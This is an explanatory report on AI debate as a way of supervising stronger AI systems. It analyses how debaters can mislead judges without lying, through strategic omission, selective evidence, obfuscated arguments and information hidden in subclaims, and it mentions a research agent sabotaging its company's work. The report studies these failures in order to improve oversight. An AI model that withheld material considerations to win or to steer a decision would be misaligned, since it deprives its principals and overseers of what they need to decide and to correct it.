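# Strategic omission of considerations by AI debaters

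## How AI debate works and what counts as an omission

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge picks the winner, which receives a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for cases in which a person cannot tell good work from bad, because the behaviour is too complex or the flaw in an answer too subtle. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can supervise systems that are more capable than they are.

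In a debate, a second AI system does part of the checking, and it has a reason to look for flaws in the first one's answer. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors know less than the experts but may still be able to tell which one has the better argument.

The method is still under development. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined how an AI company might one day use debate training to argue that its AI research agent is not sabotaging the company's work. They do not think anyone can make a strong version of that argument yet. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a narrower use, in which a weak judge reads debates to grade a stronger model's answers during training.

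Besides the debaters and the judge, a debate has a principal, the person or body that needs the result and makes the final choice. The principal may also act as judge.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate has five steps. One of Irving and colleagues' example questions is "Should we interview Eve?", where the debaters have Eve's résumé and links to past work.

1. Both debaters see the question.
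2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

One debater wins exactly when the other loses, so their probabilities of winning always add up to one. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game, in which one player gains only what the other loses. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the total is zero and the game is "zero-sum", the term most papers on debate use. The choice of scale doesn't change how the debaters should play.

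The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Unlike a school debating contest, the game does not require either debater to defend a falsehood. However, experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether the honest side wins.

The debaters learn through self-play, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. The same model can argue both sides of a large number of questions, and after each round the training algorithm makes winning moves more likely and losing moves less likely. As one side gets better at finding flaws in an argument, the other has to get better at avoiding them. Human judges are too slow and expensive for so many debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human's decision and letting it judge most of them.

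The hope is that training comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that no theory guarantees this. After training, the system can skip the debate by stopping after step 2 and giving its answer.

### Why lying should be the harder side

The method rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They explain the intuition with a photograph that two human debaters can see and the judge cannot. Bob has claimed that the animal in it is a dog. When Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye, Bob has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom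 of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to invent another that fits the rest of the picture, while Alice needs to find only one inconsistency. Each player may reveal a single pixel to the judge, and Alice can choose one that shows the inconsistency. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

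This experiment is relevant to omission because neither debater could falsify a pixel. The liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal, and it still won about one game in nine. The honest debater won the others by revealing what the liar had left out. But it always had a reason to do so, since the two had declared different digits and any pixel that hurt the liar helped its opponent.

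Later experiments used debates in words. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges are less accurate with a single AI adviser than with two debaters, at least when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Human advisers caused many of their judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that the benefit of debate depends on who is judging. These experiments score whether the judge reaches the right answer and don't measure whether the judge has heard everything that matters.

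Irving and colleagues also wrote that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, then at equilibrium both debaters may try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and each may try to uncover details or counterarguments that the other missed. This hope goes well beyond the claim about lies. A lie is a statement that the opponent can refute, but a fact that nobody mentions comes out only if one of the debaters has a reason to raise it.

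### Misleading without a false statement

Suppose a couple ask two AI debaters which of two houses to buy. One debater argues for the house at the north end of the village, which has a larger garden and a newer roof. The other argues for the house at the south end, which is cheaper and closer to the station. Each corrects the other's exaggerations until all the remaining statements are true. The judge picks the southern house, which may well be the better buy of the two.

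Both debaters have also read the council's plan for a bypass that will run past both houses. The noise would affect the houses equally, so mentioning it would not help either debater win, and neither mentions it. The verdict is correct, but the couple lack information that would have led them to look in another village.

The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing and the silence has no special meaning. A seller who mentions two possible new roads near a property, but not a third that might cut through it, tells a half-truth. A child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by telling the parents about having had "dessert", but makes a pure omission by saying nothing. The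 Court held that the securities fraud rule before it covers only half-truths, because the rule requires a statement that the missing fact makes misleading.

A debater faces a similar difficulty when its opponent leaves something out. It can attack a half-truth by supplying the missing part, and Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other player exposes it. In the house debate, nobody mentioned roads, so there was no statement to attack, and neither player had a reason to bring the subject up.

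Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe can pick evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. Holland and colleagues worry about the extra information a debater can convey, but the same freedom also lets it leave information out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own proposal, since a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading.

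### Considerations, materiality and omission

A consideration is a fact, consequence or interest that bears on a decision, such as the bypass, the garden or the walk to the station. It is material if knowing about it would change the principal's choice, or could reasonably do so.

Courts have long had to decide where to set that threshold. In the US Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), shareholders had voted on selling their company's assets after reading a statement that allegedly omitted facts. The Court ruled that an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would have given it weight when voting. No one has to prove that the fact would have changed the outcome of the vote. The Court rejected a looser test, which would have covered any fact a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important, because managers afraid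 of being sued would then bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The same concern applies to AI debaters, since an important point can be hard to find in a list of two hundred.

Materiality depends partly on who the principal is. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court's ruling on what doctors must tell their patients, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Similarly, a buyer with severe asthma may care about exhaust fumes that most buyers would put up with, but the debaters may not know this about the principal.

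An omission is a material consideration that does not appear in the debate, whatever the reason. It is strategic for a debater that knows about the consideration and does better by not raising it. The same omission can have a different cause for each debater. For example, one may have read the council's plan and kept quiet about it, while the other never came across it.

A debater's ignorance leaves the principal just as uninformed as strategic omission does, but better research by the debaters can fix it. A debater that strategically omits something already knows it, so either the reward or the questions put to the debater have to change. Harmless brevity differs from both because it leaves out nothing material. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception by language models, exclude answers that merely abbreviate, leave out irrelevant details or protect private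 information. They also exclude open refusals to disclose something, since the reader at least knows that something is missing.

Brevity is harmful when it leads a debater to omit a material fact. Debaters can make only a limited number of statements, so a debater that uses one to mention the bypass has one fewer for the roof. A debater can therefore do better by leaving out a fact even if that fact would not have hurt its case.

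*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts omission as one of three ways a language model can mislead, along with fabricating content and framing true statements misleadingly. It uses the term "strategic deception" only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. Strategic omission, as defined in this report, requires less. If a model lost self-play games when it mentioned the bypass, training may have made it habitually leave the bypass out without planning to. Shi and colleagues would classify that as a side effect of training, though the couple lose the same information as they would if the model had planned the omission.

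One method Shi and colleagues list is to compare a model's behaviour under different incentives. If a model describes the bypass in reply to a neutral question but leaves it out when arguing to win, the omission is not due to ignorance. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission. They say this is because the designer must specify what the model should have said before scoring an omission.

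### Picking an answer and informing a choice

A debate can be used to find the right answer to a question, such as whether a proof contains an error, or to give the principal considerations to weigh by their own values. Whether a town should build a bypass calls for the second use. Debaters can argue about traffic forecasts and noise levels, but they cannot decide for the residents how much quiet a shorter drive is worth.

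Most work on debate is about picking the right answer. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Irving and colleagues thought it easy to be sceptical that debate would work for complex moral questions, even for someone who accepts that it works for telling cats from dogs, and OpenAI left tests on value-laden questions for later when it announced the method. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a true answer to go by. Its main findings are about how persuasive the debaters are and how good their arguments look, which are separate from coverage, the share of the material considerations that a debate contains.

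If the purpose of a debate is to pick an answer, an omission may do no harm. A judge can reach the right verdict on incomplete evidence, and the user of a trained system may never read a debate. Researchers can find out whether an omission misled the judge by running debates on questions whose answers they already know.

When a debate is meant to inform a choice, its output is the set of considerations the debaters raise. The choice can't be checked against a correct answer, because two people with the same complete list of considerations may reasonably choose differently. This means nobody can tell from the choice alone whether the list was incomplete.

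The *Montgomery* case shows how this can go wrong with a well-meaning expert. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, accepted that this was a high risk but did not mention it. McLellan believed that a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely, that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, and that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. Montgomery had voiced worries about the baby's size more than once. McLellan testified that she would have answered a question about specific risks, but Montgomery did not know which question to ask. The baby's shoulder got stuck during the birth, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

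The lower courts had asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the silence as proper, and found that it did. The UK Supreme Court's test is instead based on what the patient would have found significant. Doctors could use medical knowledge to estimate how likely an injury was, but not to determine how Montgomery should weigh that chance against an operation. She had no opportunity to weigh the risk herself because she had never heard of it.

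A principal who relies on AI debaters may be in a weaker position than Montgomery, who could in principle have asked another doctor. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from learning facts about the world that people have not. If so, there may be no human expert who would notice an omission. Will two AI debaters, each trained to win, tell the principal every material consideration, including those that both would do better to omit?

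## What debate protocols guarantee and what they leave unsaid

A debate protocol is the set of rules on who may speak, what they may say and how the judge picks the winner. Since 2018, researchers have proved theorems about several protocols, all of them about reaching the right answer to a question. None of the theorems guarantees that the debaters will mention everything relevant to the question. Irving and colleagues ruled out that aim when they proposed debate.

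### One path through the arguments

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks, "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure. A judge who had forgotten about the passport might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers, and one who had never heard of expedited service might have settled on Alaska after Alice's objection.

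This debate leaves out many relevant facts. Irving and colleagues give as examples that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, that it is currently February, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. "What we do not do is list all arguments", they write. The debaters also have to stick to their first answers. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. But they are describing debaters at the end of training, which should already be using their best arguments, so Alice should have opened with Hawaii if it were the best destination.

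Debate is designed this way because there are far too many possible arguments to show to a person. Every statement allows many replies, and every reply allows many more, so the possible debates form a tree. A single debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on all possible continuations. An amateur can't examine those, but can watch two strong players finish one game and see who wins. The loser chose every move to avoid losing, so its defeat is evidence that its other options were no better. Similarly, if a strong debater can't defeat the answer "Bali" with the objection it thinks best, its other objections would probably have failed too. A weak debater's defeat is much poorer evidence, because the debater may have missed a better objection.

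The design also saves the judge's time. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters show the judge only small parts of a long answer, such as a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works, and that one debater can warn about a danger in the answer while most of the text stays hidden.

Their experiment with handwritten digits supports the rule against changing answers. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four.

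To keep debates short, another rule lets a debater win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent has made several other points. In human debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving a point unanswered. Irving and colleagues think judges may find this difference unintuitive and need explicit instructions about it. The rule makes sense when a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, since one faulty step is then enough to reject it. However, someone who wants to know all the drawbacks of a plan will hear only the one the winner needed.

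### What the PSPACE theorem shows

Irving and colleagues support the idea of a single path with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a computer program that reads the debate and outputs true or false. The program must be fast, meaning its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, for example as its square or cube.

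On its own, such a program can answer only the questions it can work out itself. With one AI system to propose solutions, it can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. With a second AI system to criticise the first, it can handle solutions whose flaws are easy to check once someone has pointed them out. Further rounds let the debaters find flaws in the alleged flaws, and so on. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

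For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second of these ranges.
3. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes 15–16.
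4. Alice has to say which number she means, and names 15. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about how many primes there are up to a billion takes about 30 rounds, although there are more than 50 million such primes. But by the end of the debate about the first 16 numbers, the judge has not seen a list of the six primes. It has learned that Alice's answer of seven is wrong, but not that the correct answer is six.

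The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that someone has chosen a judge to suit the problem. In the prime-counting debate, everyone agrees in advance on what a prime is and that the counts for the two halves must add up to the total, but a couple choosing a house have no agreed rule for which considerations matter.

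### When silence counts as agreement

A short debate can settle a large question only if the judge treats most unchallenged claims as true. The photograph game shows why this can be reasonable. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so Irving and colleagues count his failure to do so as an admission that she is telling the truth.

They apply the same reasoning to a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. This concedes everything before that lemma, so she can't retreat to an earlier step if Bob defends the lemma well. Her claim doesn't cover the pages after the lemma, which may contain ten more mistakes.

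An opponent's silence is good evidence for a claim only if the opponent could have refuted it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the opponent could not. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which may be beyond both debaters. If Bob challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one that Alice is right about. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier experiments.

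The opponent also needs a turn to reply and something to gain from replying. If Alice has already found one decisive flaw, she has no reason to attack Bob's other claims, so her silence about them doesn't mean she agrees. The judge has to be open to the objection as well. Irving and colleagues worry about cases where the judge already believes a false statement. Bob's best argument against it may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A debater that expects the judge to reject a true objection may do better to leave it out.

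Even when all of these conditions hold, the judge can infer something from silence only about claims or answers that were open to the debaters. In the vacation debate, either debater could have opened with Hawaii, so if both play optimally and neither mentions it, the judge can conclude that Hawaii would not have beaten the winner. The judge doesn't learn why, so a traveller who later decides that beaches matter more than expected can't use the debate to re-rank the destinations. In the house debate, the couple asked only about two houses, so the debaters' silence about other villages is no evidence about whether the couple should look there. And no one claimed that the village would stay quiet, so neither debater conceded anything by not mentioning the bypass.

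*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models a debate in which the true state of the world determines which actions each debater has available, and a designer chooses the rule that names the winner. The paper starts from the idea that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. If a debater leaves out an argument in this setting, it may not have had that argument available, or the rule may have given it no reason to use it.

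### Combining several lines of evidence

Many decisions depend on several considerations at once, but a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry about debate. As a workaround, they propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. They say this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, as in counting primes, but they don't know whether it gives the right result in general.

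The house debate illustrates the difficulty. Suppose one debater concludes that the southern house is better overall because of its price and the short walk to the station. The other debater can challenge the price or time the walk. But the conclusion also depends on how much the couple would pay for a larger garden, and the debaters could not agree in advance on an operation that would supply that number.

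Probabilistic evidence raises another problem. When an argument combines several weak clues into a strong case, an opponent who can win by exposing one weak point will easily find one. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. For averages over a large data set, the debaters can keep dividing the data into smaller groups, as they do with the primes, but this takes more rounds and the judge has to understand how the debaters describe each group.

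Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare confidently. To defeat her, Bob would need an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an advantage of Alaska the judge considers incomparable to it. This rule would bring a tradeoff into the debate, but Alice needs to present only enough of it to show that the choice is hard and can omit the rest.

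### A model in which debaters can mislead only by omission

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simplified game called feature debate, in which the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all the values, and the judge sees only the ones they reveal. The question is about a quantity that depends on some of the features, such as the probability that a treatment is dangerous. Each debater states an answer between 0 and 1. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature each per round, for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features.

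The debaters always report the values correctly, because the judge could check a feature and punish a lie. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them correctly after every revealed feature, and ends up with an estimate. The first debater's reward is

|estimate − second debater's answer| − |estimate − first debater's answer|,

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants the estimate to end up close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The judge has one important weakness. It treats the revealed features as if they had come up by chance, and ignores the fact that the debaters chose them. It therefore learns nothing from what the debaters leave out.

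Kovařík and Carey proved that when each debater has N turns, optimal debaters give the correct answer if it depends on at most N features. A debater can reveal all the relevant features by itself, whatever its opponent does, and the judge's estimate then equals the truth, so a debater that gave a wrong answer would lose to one that gave the right answer.

Even with this result, the judge may still not see the relevant features. Once both debaters have given the same correct answer, the formula gives each a reward of zero whatever they reveal, so they could spend all 2N turns on irrelevant features without doing any worse. The answer is correct because either debater could have revealed the relevant features if the other had given a wrong answer.

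If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the guarantee can fail completely. Kovařík and Carey measure error as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, with a maximum of 1. They prove that the error can reach this maximum, and that the expected error is 1/2 for some questions. This happens when considerations matter only in combination.

Suppose two medicines, A and B, are harmless separately but dangerous together. A doctor acting as judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient takes A and, independently, a 10% chance that the patient takes B. The doctor therefore initially puts the chance of danger at 1%. The debaters know that the patient takes both, and each may reveal one fact.

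Alice gives the true answer, 100%, and reveals that the patient takes A. The doctor's estimate rises to 10%. Bob, who answered 10%, reveals the patient's shoe size, so the estimate stays at 10% and matches his answer. Alice's reward is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and Bob's is +0.9. The result is the same if Bob goes first. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 10%, although they both know that the patient is in danger. With two turns each, Alice could reveal both medicines and win with the true answer.

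The error in this example is 0.9, and it gets closer to 1 as the two medicines become rarer. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by using features that seem so improbable in advance that the judge's estimate stays at zero until the last one is revealed.

A staircase light with two switches illustrates the expected error of 1/2. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch therefore doesn't help someone guess whether the light is on. If the debaters have one turn each, either of them can keep the judge's estimate at 50% by talking about something else. The best answer for both is therefore 50%, which is always wrong by 1/2 because the light is either on or off.

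In both examples, the debaters are strict opponents and have not agreed to stay silent. A longer debate would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know how many features matter. A principal who asks for help because the considerations are unfamiliar usually won't know that.

Debaters can also waste each other's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe questions in which one feature looks alarming and a second explains it away. A dishonest debater reveals the first feature, and its opponent has to use a turn to reveal the second. In harder versions, the opponent needs several turns to answer a single distraction. Those turns can't be used for other considerations.

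The results are better if the considerations are independent pieces of evidence whose strengths add up. Kovařík and Carey think this is often a reasonable approximation when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Suppose four points favour buying the car, with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four points of the same strengths count against it. If each debater has two turns, both use their two strongest points, which total 7 on each side and cancel out. The unused points total 3 on each side, so they would cancel out too. The judge's estimate is therefore exactly right, although the debaters have left out half of the considerations. In general, the error depends on the difference between the unused evidence on the two sides, not on its total amount.

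A feature that supports neither answer has a strength of zero in this model. Kovařík and Carey call such features irrelevant, and a debater turns to them only when it has run out of useful ones. If the question were which of the two houses is better, the bypass would be irrelevant, because the noise affects both equally. Kovařík and Carey also show that the judge can stop the debate early without changing the result, once the losing debater can no longer catch up. This would save time but leave out any considerations not yet raised.

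Besides revealing single facts, real debaters can make general claims and commit to consequences that the opponent can test. Kovařík and Carey expect this to make debates much more efficient. They also name selective use of evidence as a possible failure that needs its own countermeasures. One idea they mention is to check whether a debate helps a person pass an exam on the subject, which would measure what the person has learned and not just whether the verdict is right.

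### Later protocols check what people have specified

Later theoretical work has mostly tried to make debate practical for AI systems with limited computing power and judges with limited time. In the theorems, "completeness" means only that an honest debater with a correct answer can win, and "soundness" means only that a debater with a wrong answer can't expect to win against an honest opponent. A protocol can therefore be complete even if the debate has very low coverage of the relevant considerations.

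*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, follows a set of instructions and writes down every step. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Under certain conditions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The protocol works only for tasks that people could in principle check by reading Alice's full record.

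Their main example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan with four steps:

1. Search for studies on the subject.
2. Discard those with clear flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results using a named statistical model.
4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

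Alice follows the plan. When she excludes a study as flawed, she also estimates the probability that a person would agree, such as 75%. If Bob disputes the exclusion, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her estimate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this plan is the computation their theorem applies to. Suppose caffeine also makes students sleep less. A student deciding how much coffee to drink would want to know this, but the plan covers only exam performance, so Alice makes no mistake by ignoring sleep. If Bob stopped the debate to object to the omission, the judge would find that Alice had carried out the disputed step correctly, and Bob would lose.

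In another version, Alice writes the plan herself and has to justify each step, which gives Bob more to attack. For instance, if her plan never checks the quality of the studies, he may be able to show that her justification is wrong. But the question is still whether caffeine improves learning, so a plan that ignores sleep can be a good answer.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. The debaters, Alice and Bob, and the judge know in advance which function of the input they are computing. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one error. The judge reads Bob's message, looks up the disputed step and checks it. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits and relies on Bob's acceptance for everything else. A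 principal with more time could read the whole record, but it would contain only the steps of the chosen function and none of the facts that the function ignores.

Some computations that consult human judgement may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single AI system proves to the judge that it has done such a computation correctly, which can make the result trustworthy.

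The prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with obfuscated arguments by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a human can judge. In the example of the very large number, Bob can spread his doubt over all the ranges instead of having to find the one that contains the factor. Alice gets little reward because she can't tell where his figures are wrong either.

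The guarantee requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the main claim. An honest Alice who can't find a stable argument may lose even though she is right, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to win. This protection against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

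Under this division of labour, Bob contributes only probabilities, so he cannot bring up a fact that Alice has left out. If he suspects that something is missing, he can lower his estimate, but the judge won't find out why. Alice also needs only one stable argument, and she chooses which one to present. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the original proposal. They list as open problems systematic errors in human judgement and the possibility that debaters hide information in the smaller claims.

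*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this protocol. Its guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the correct published papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. Bob picks one of the papers she counts as support at random and examines it closely. If the main claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers must be wrongly classified, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob can win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

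Bob's chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of an argument, so the debaters must repeat the debate more times as levels are added. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions.

The proof assumes that everyone agrees at the start on a rule for turning the answers on the smaller claims into an answer on the main one. The rule must give the right result whenever the smaller answers are right. So if Alice's main claim is false, at least one of her smaller claims must be false too, which gives Bob an error to find.

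A debater can win with a false claim by leaving out evidence. Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 40 support a claim and 60 don't. Alice lists the 40 that support it and only 20 of the others. Two thirds of the papers on her list now support the claim, and everything she says about each one is true. Bob can examine as many of them as he likes without finding a lie, so Alice wins. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the agreed rule to reject any list that would lead to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that the rule does this. To apply the guarantee, the judge must therefore be able to recognise that 40 papers are missing before Bob starts checking the 60 she listed.

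## When opposed interests force a consideration into the open

No theorem guarantees that debaters will raise every relevant consideration, but there is good reason to expect them to raise many. One debater's loss is the other's gain, so if one wants to hide a fact, the other usually wants to use it.

### Why the debaters can't both prefer silence

Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning if nobody mentions a certain consideration, and a 50% + d chance if somebody does. Bob wins whenever Alice loses, so mentioning it changes his chance from 50% to 50% − d. Alice does better by raising the consideration if d is positive, and Bob does if d is negative, so they can't both prefer silence.

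In the house debate, suppose the northern house has a damp cellar, and telling the couple would cut the northern debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That debater would rather keep quiet, but its opponent gains the same 20 points by mentioning the damp. If a single estate agent were advising the couple instead, the agent could leave it out.

The argument works for any judge whose reaction both debaters can predict. A judge who panics about damp gives the southern debater even more reason to bring it up. But the argument doesn't show that the judge will give the damp the right weight after hearing about it.

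Silence can still survive in six ways:

- The consideration doesn't affect who wins. Then d is zero, and neither debater has a reason to raise it.
- The debaters expect different reactions. Alice thinks that mentioning a rise in local taxes would cost her 5 points, and Bob thinks it would cost him 5 points. At least one of them is wrong, but both keep quiet.
- Raising the consideration uses up scarce space. A debater with one statement left will skip a point worth 3 percentage points to make one worth 5.
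- The debater can't prove it. If the judge ignores unsupported claims, a true rumour about the neighbours wins nothing.
- A debater has aims beyond winning. For instance, the company that built both debaters may also have the contract for the bypass.
- Neither debater knows about it.

The cases that involve space or outside aims have the same structure. Suppose raising the consideration costs Alice an amount a and Bob an amount b, measured in the same units as the chance of winning. Alice raises it only if d is greater than a, and Bob only if −d is greater than b. Both stay silent whenever

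−b ≤ d ≤ a.

If each debater would give up 2 percentage points to avoid a subject, every consideration that shifts the odds by less than that stays out of the debate. When d is exactly zero, even the slightest wish to avoid the subject is enough to keep it out. Whether a consideration comes up depends on how far it would move the verdict, which can be very different from how much it matters to the principal.

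### A harm that both options share

Suppose a town is choosing between two flood defence plans. The judge values plan A at 10, plan B at 9 and doing nothing at 7. Both plans would destroy the same fishery, a loss of 4 that the judge doesn't know about.

| Option | Value before hearing about the fishery | Value after hearing about it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 6 |
| Plan B | 9 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 7 |

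If the debate is only between A and B, plan A is ahead by 1 whether or not the fishery comes up. The debater for B can't win by mentioning it, because it counts against B as much as A, and the debater for A is already winning. So d is zero for a fact that should change the town's decision. The town builds plan A and ends up with 6, when it could have had 7 by doing nothing.

A bigger harm would not bring the fishery into the debate. If the fishery were worth 400, the gap between the plans would still be 1, so the debaters would have no more reason to mention the fishery than if it were worth nothing.

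A difference between the harms does help. If plan B would only damage the fishery, for a loss of 1, the true values are 6 for A and 8 for B, and the debater for B can win by bringing up the fishery. Even a small difference may be enough if the judge is more likely to hesitate when two options are close. Suppose the losses are 4 for A and 3.5 for B, which narrows the gap from 1 to 0.5. The debater for B improves its chances by explaining what plan A does to the fishery, and the debater for A then has to point out that plan B does nearly as much harm. The town has then heard enough to see that doing nothing beats both plans.

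A third debater, arguing for doing nothing, would also raise the fishery, because doing so would let that debater win instead of lose. But someone has to think of including that debater. The other obvious remedy is to let the judge reject both plans, and its effect depends on how the debaters are rewarded when that happens.

### What a single adviser reveals

Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among parties who supply verifiable information will bring out everything relevant. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables matter and what the parties want.

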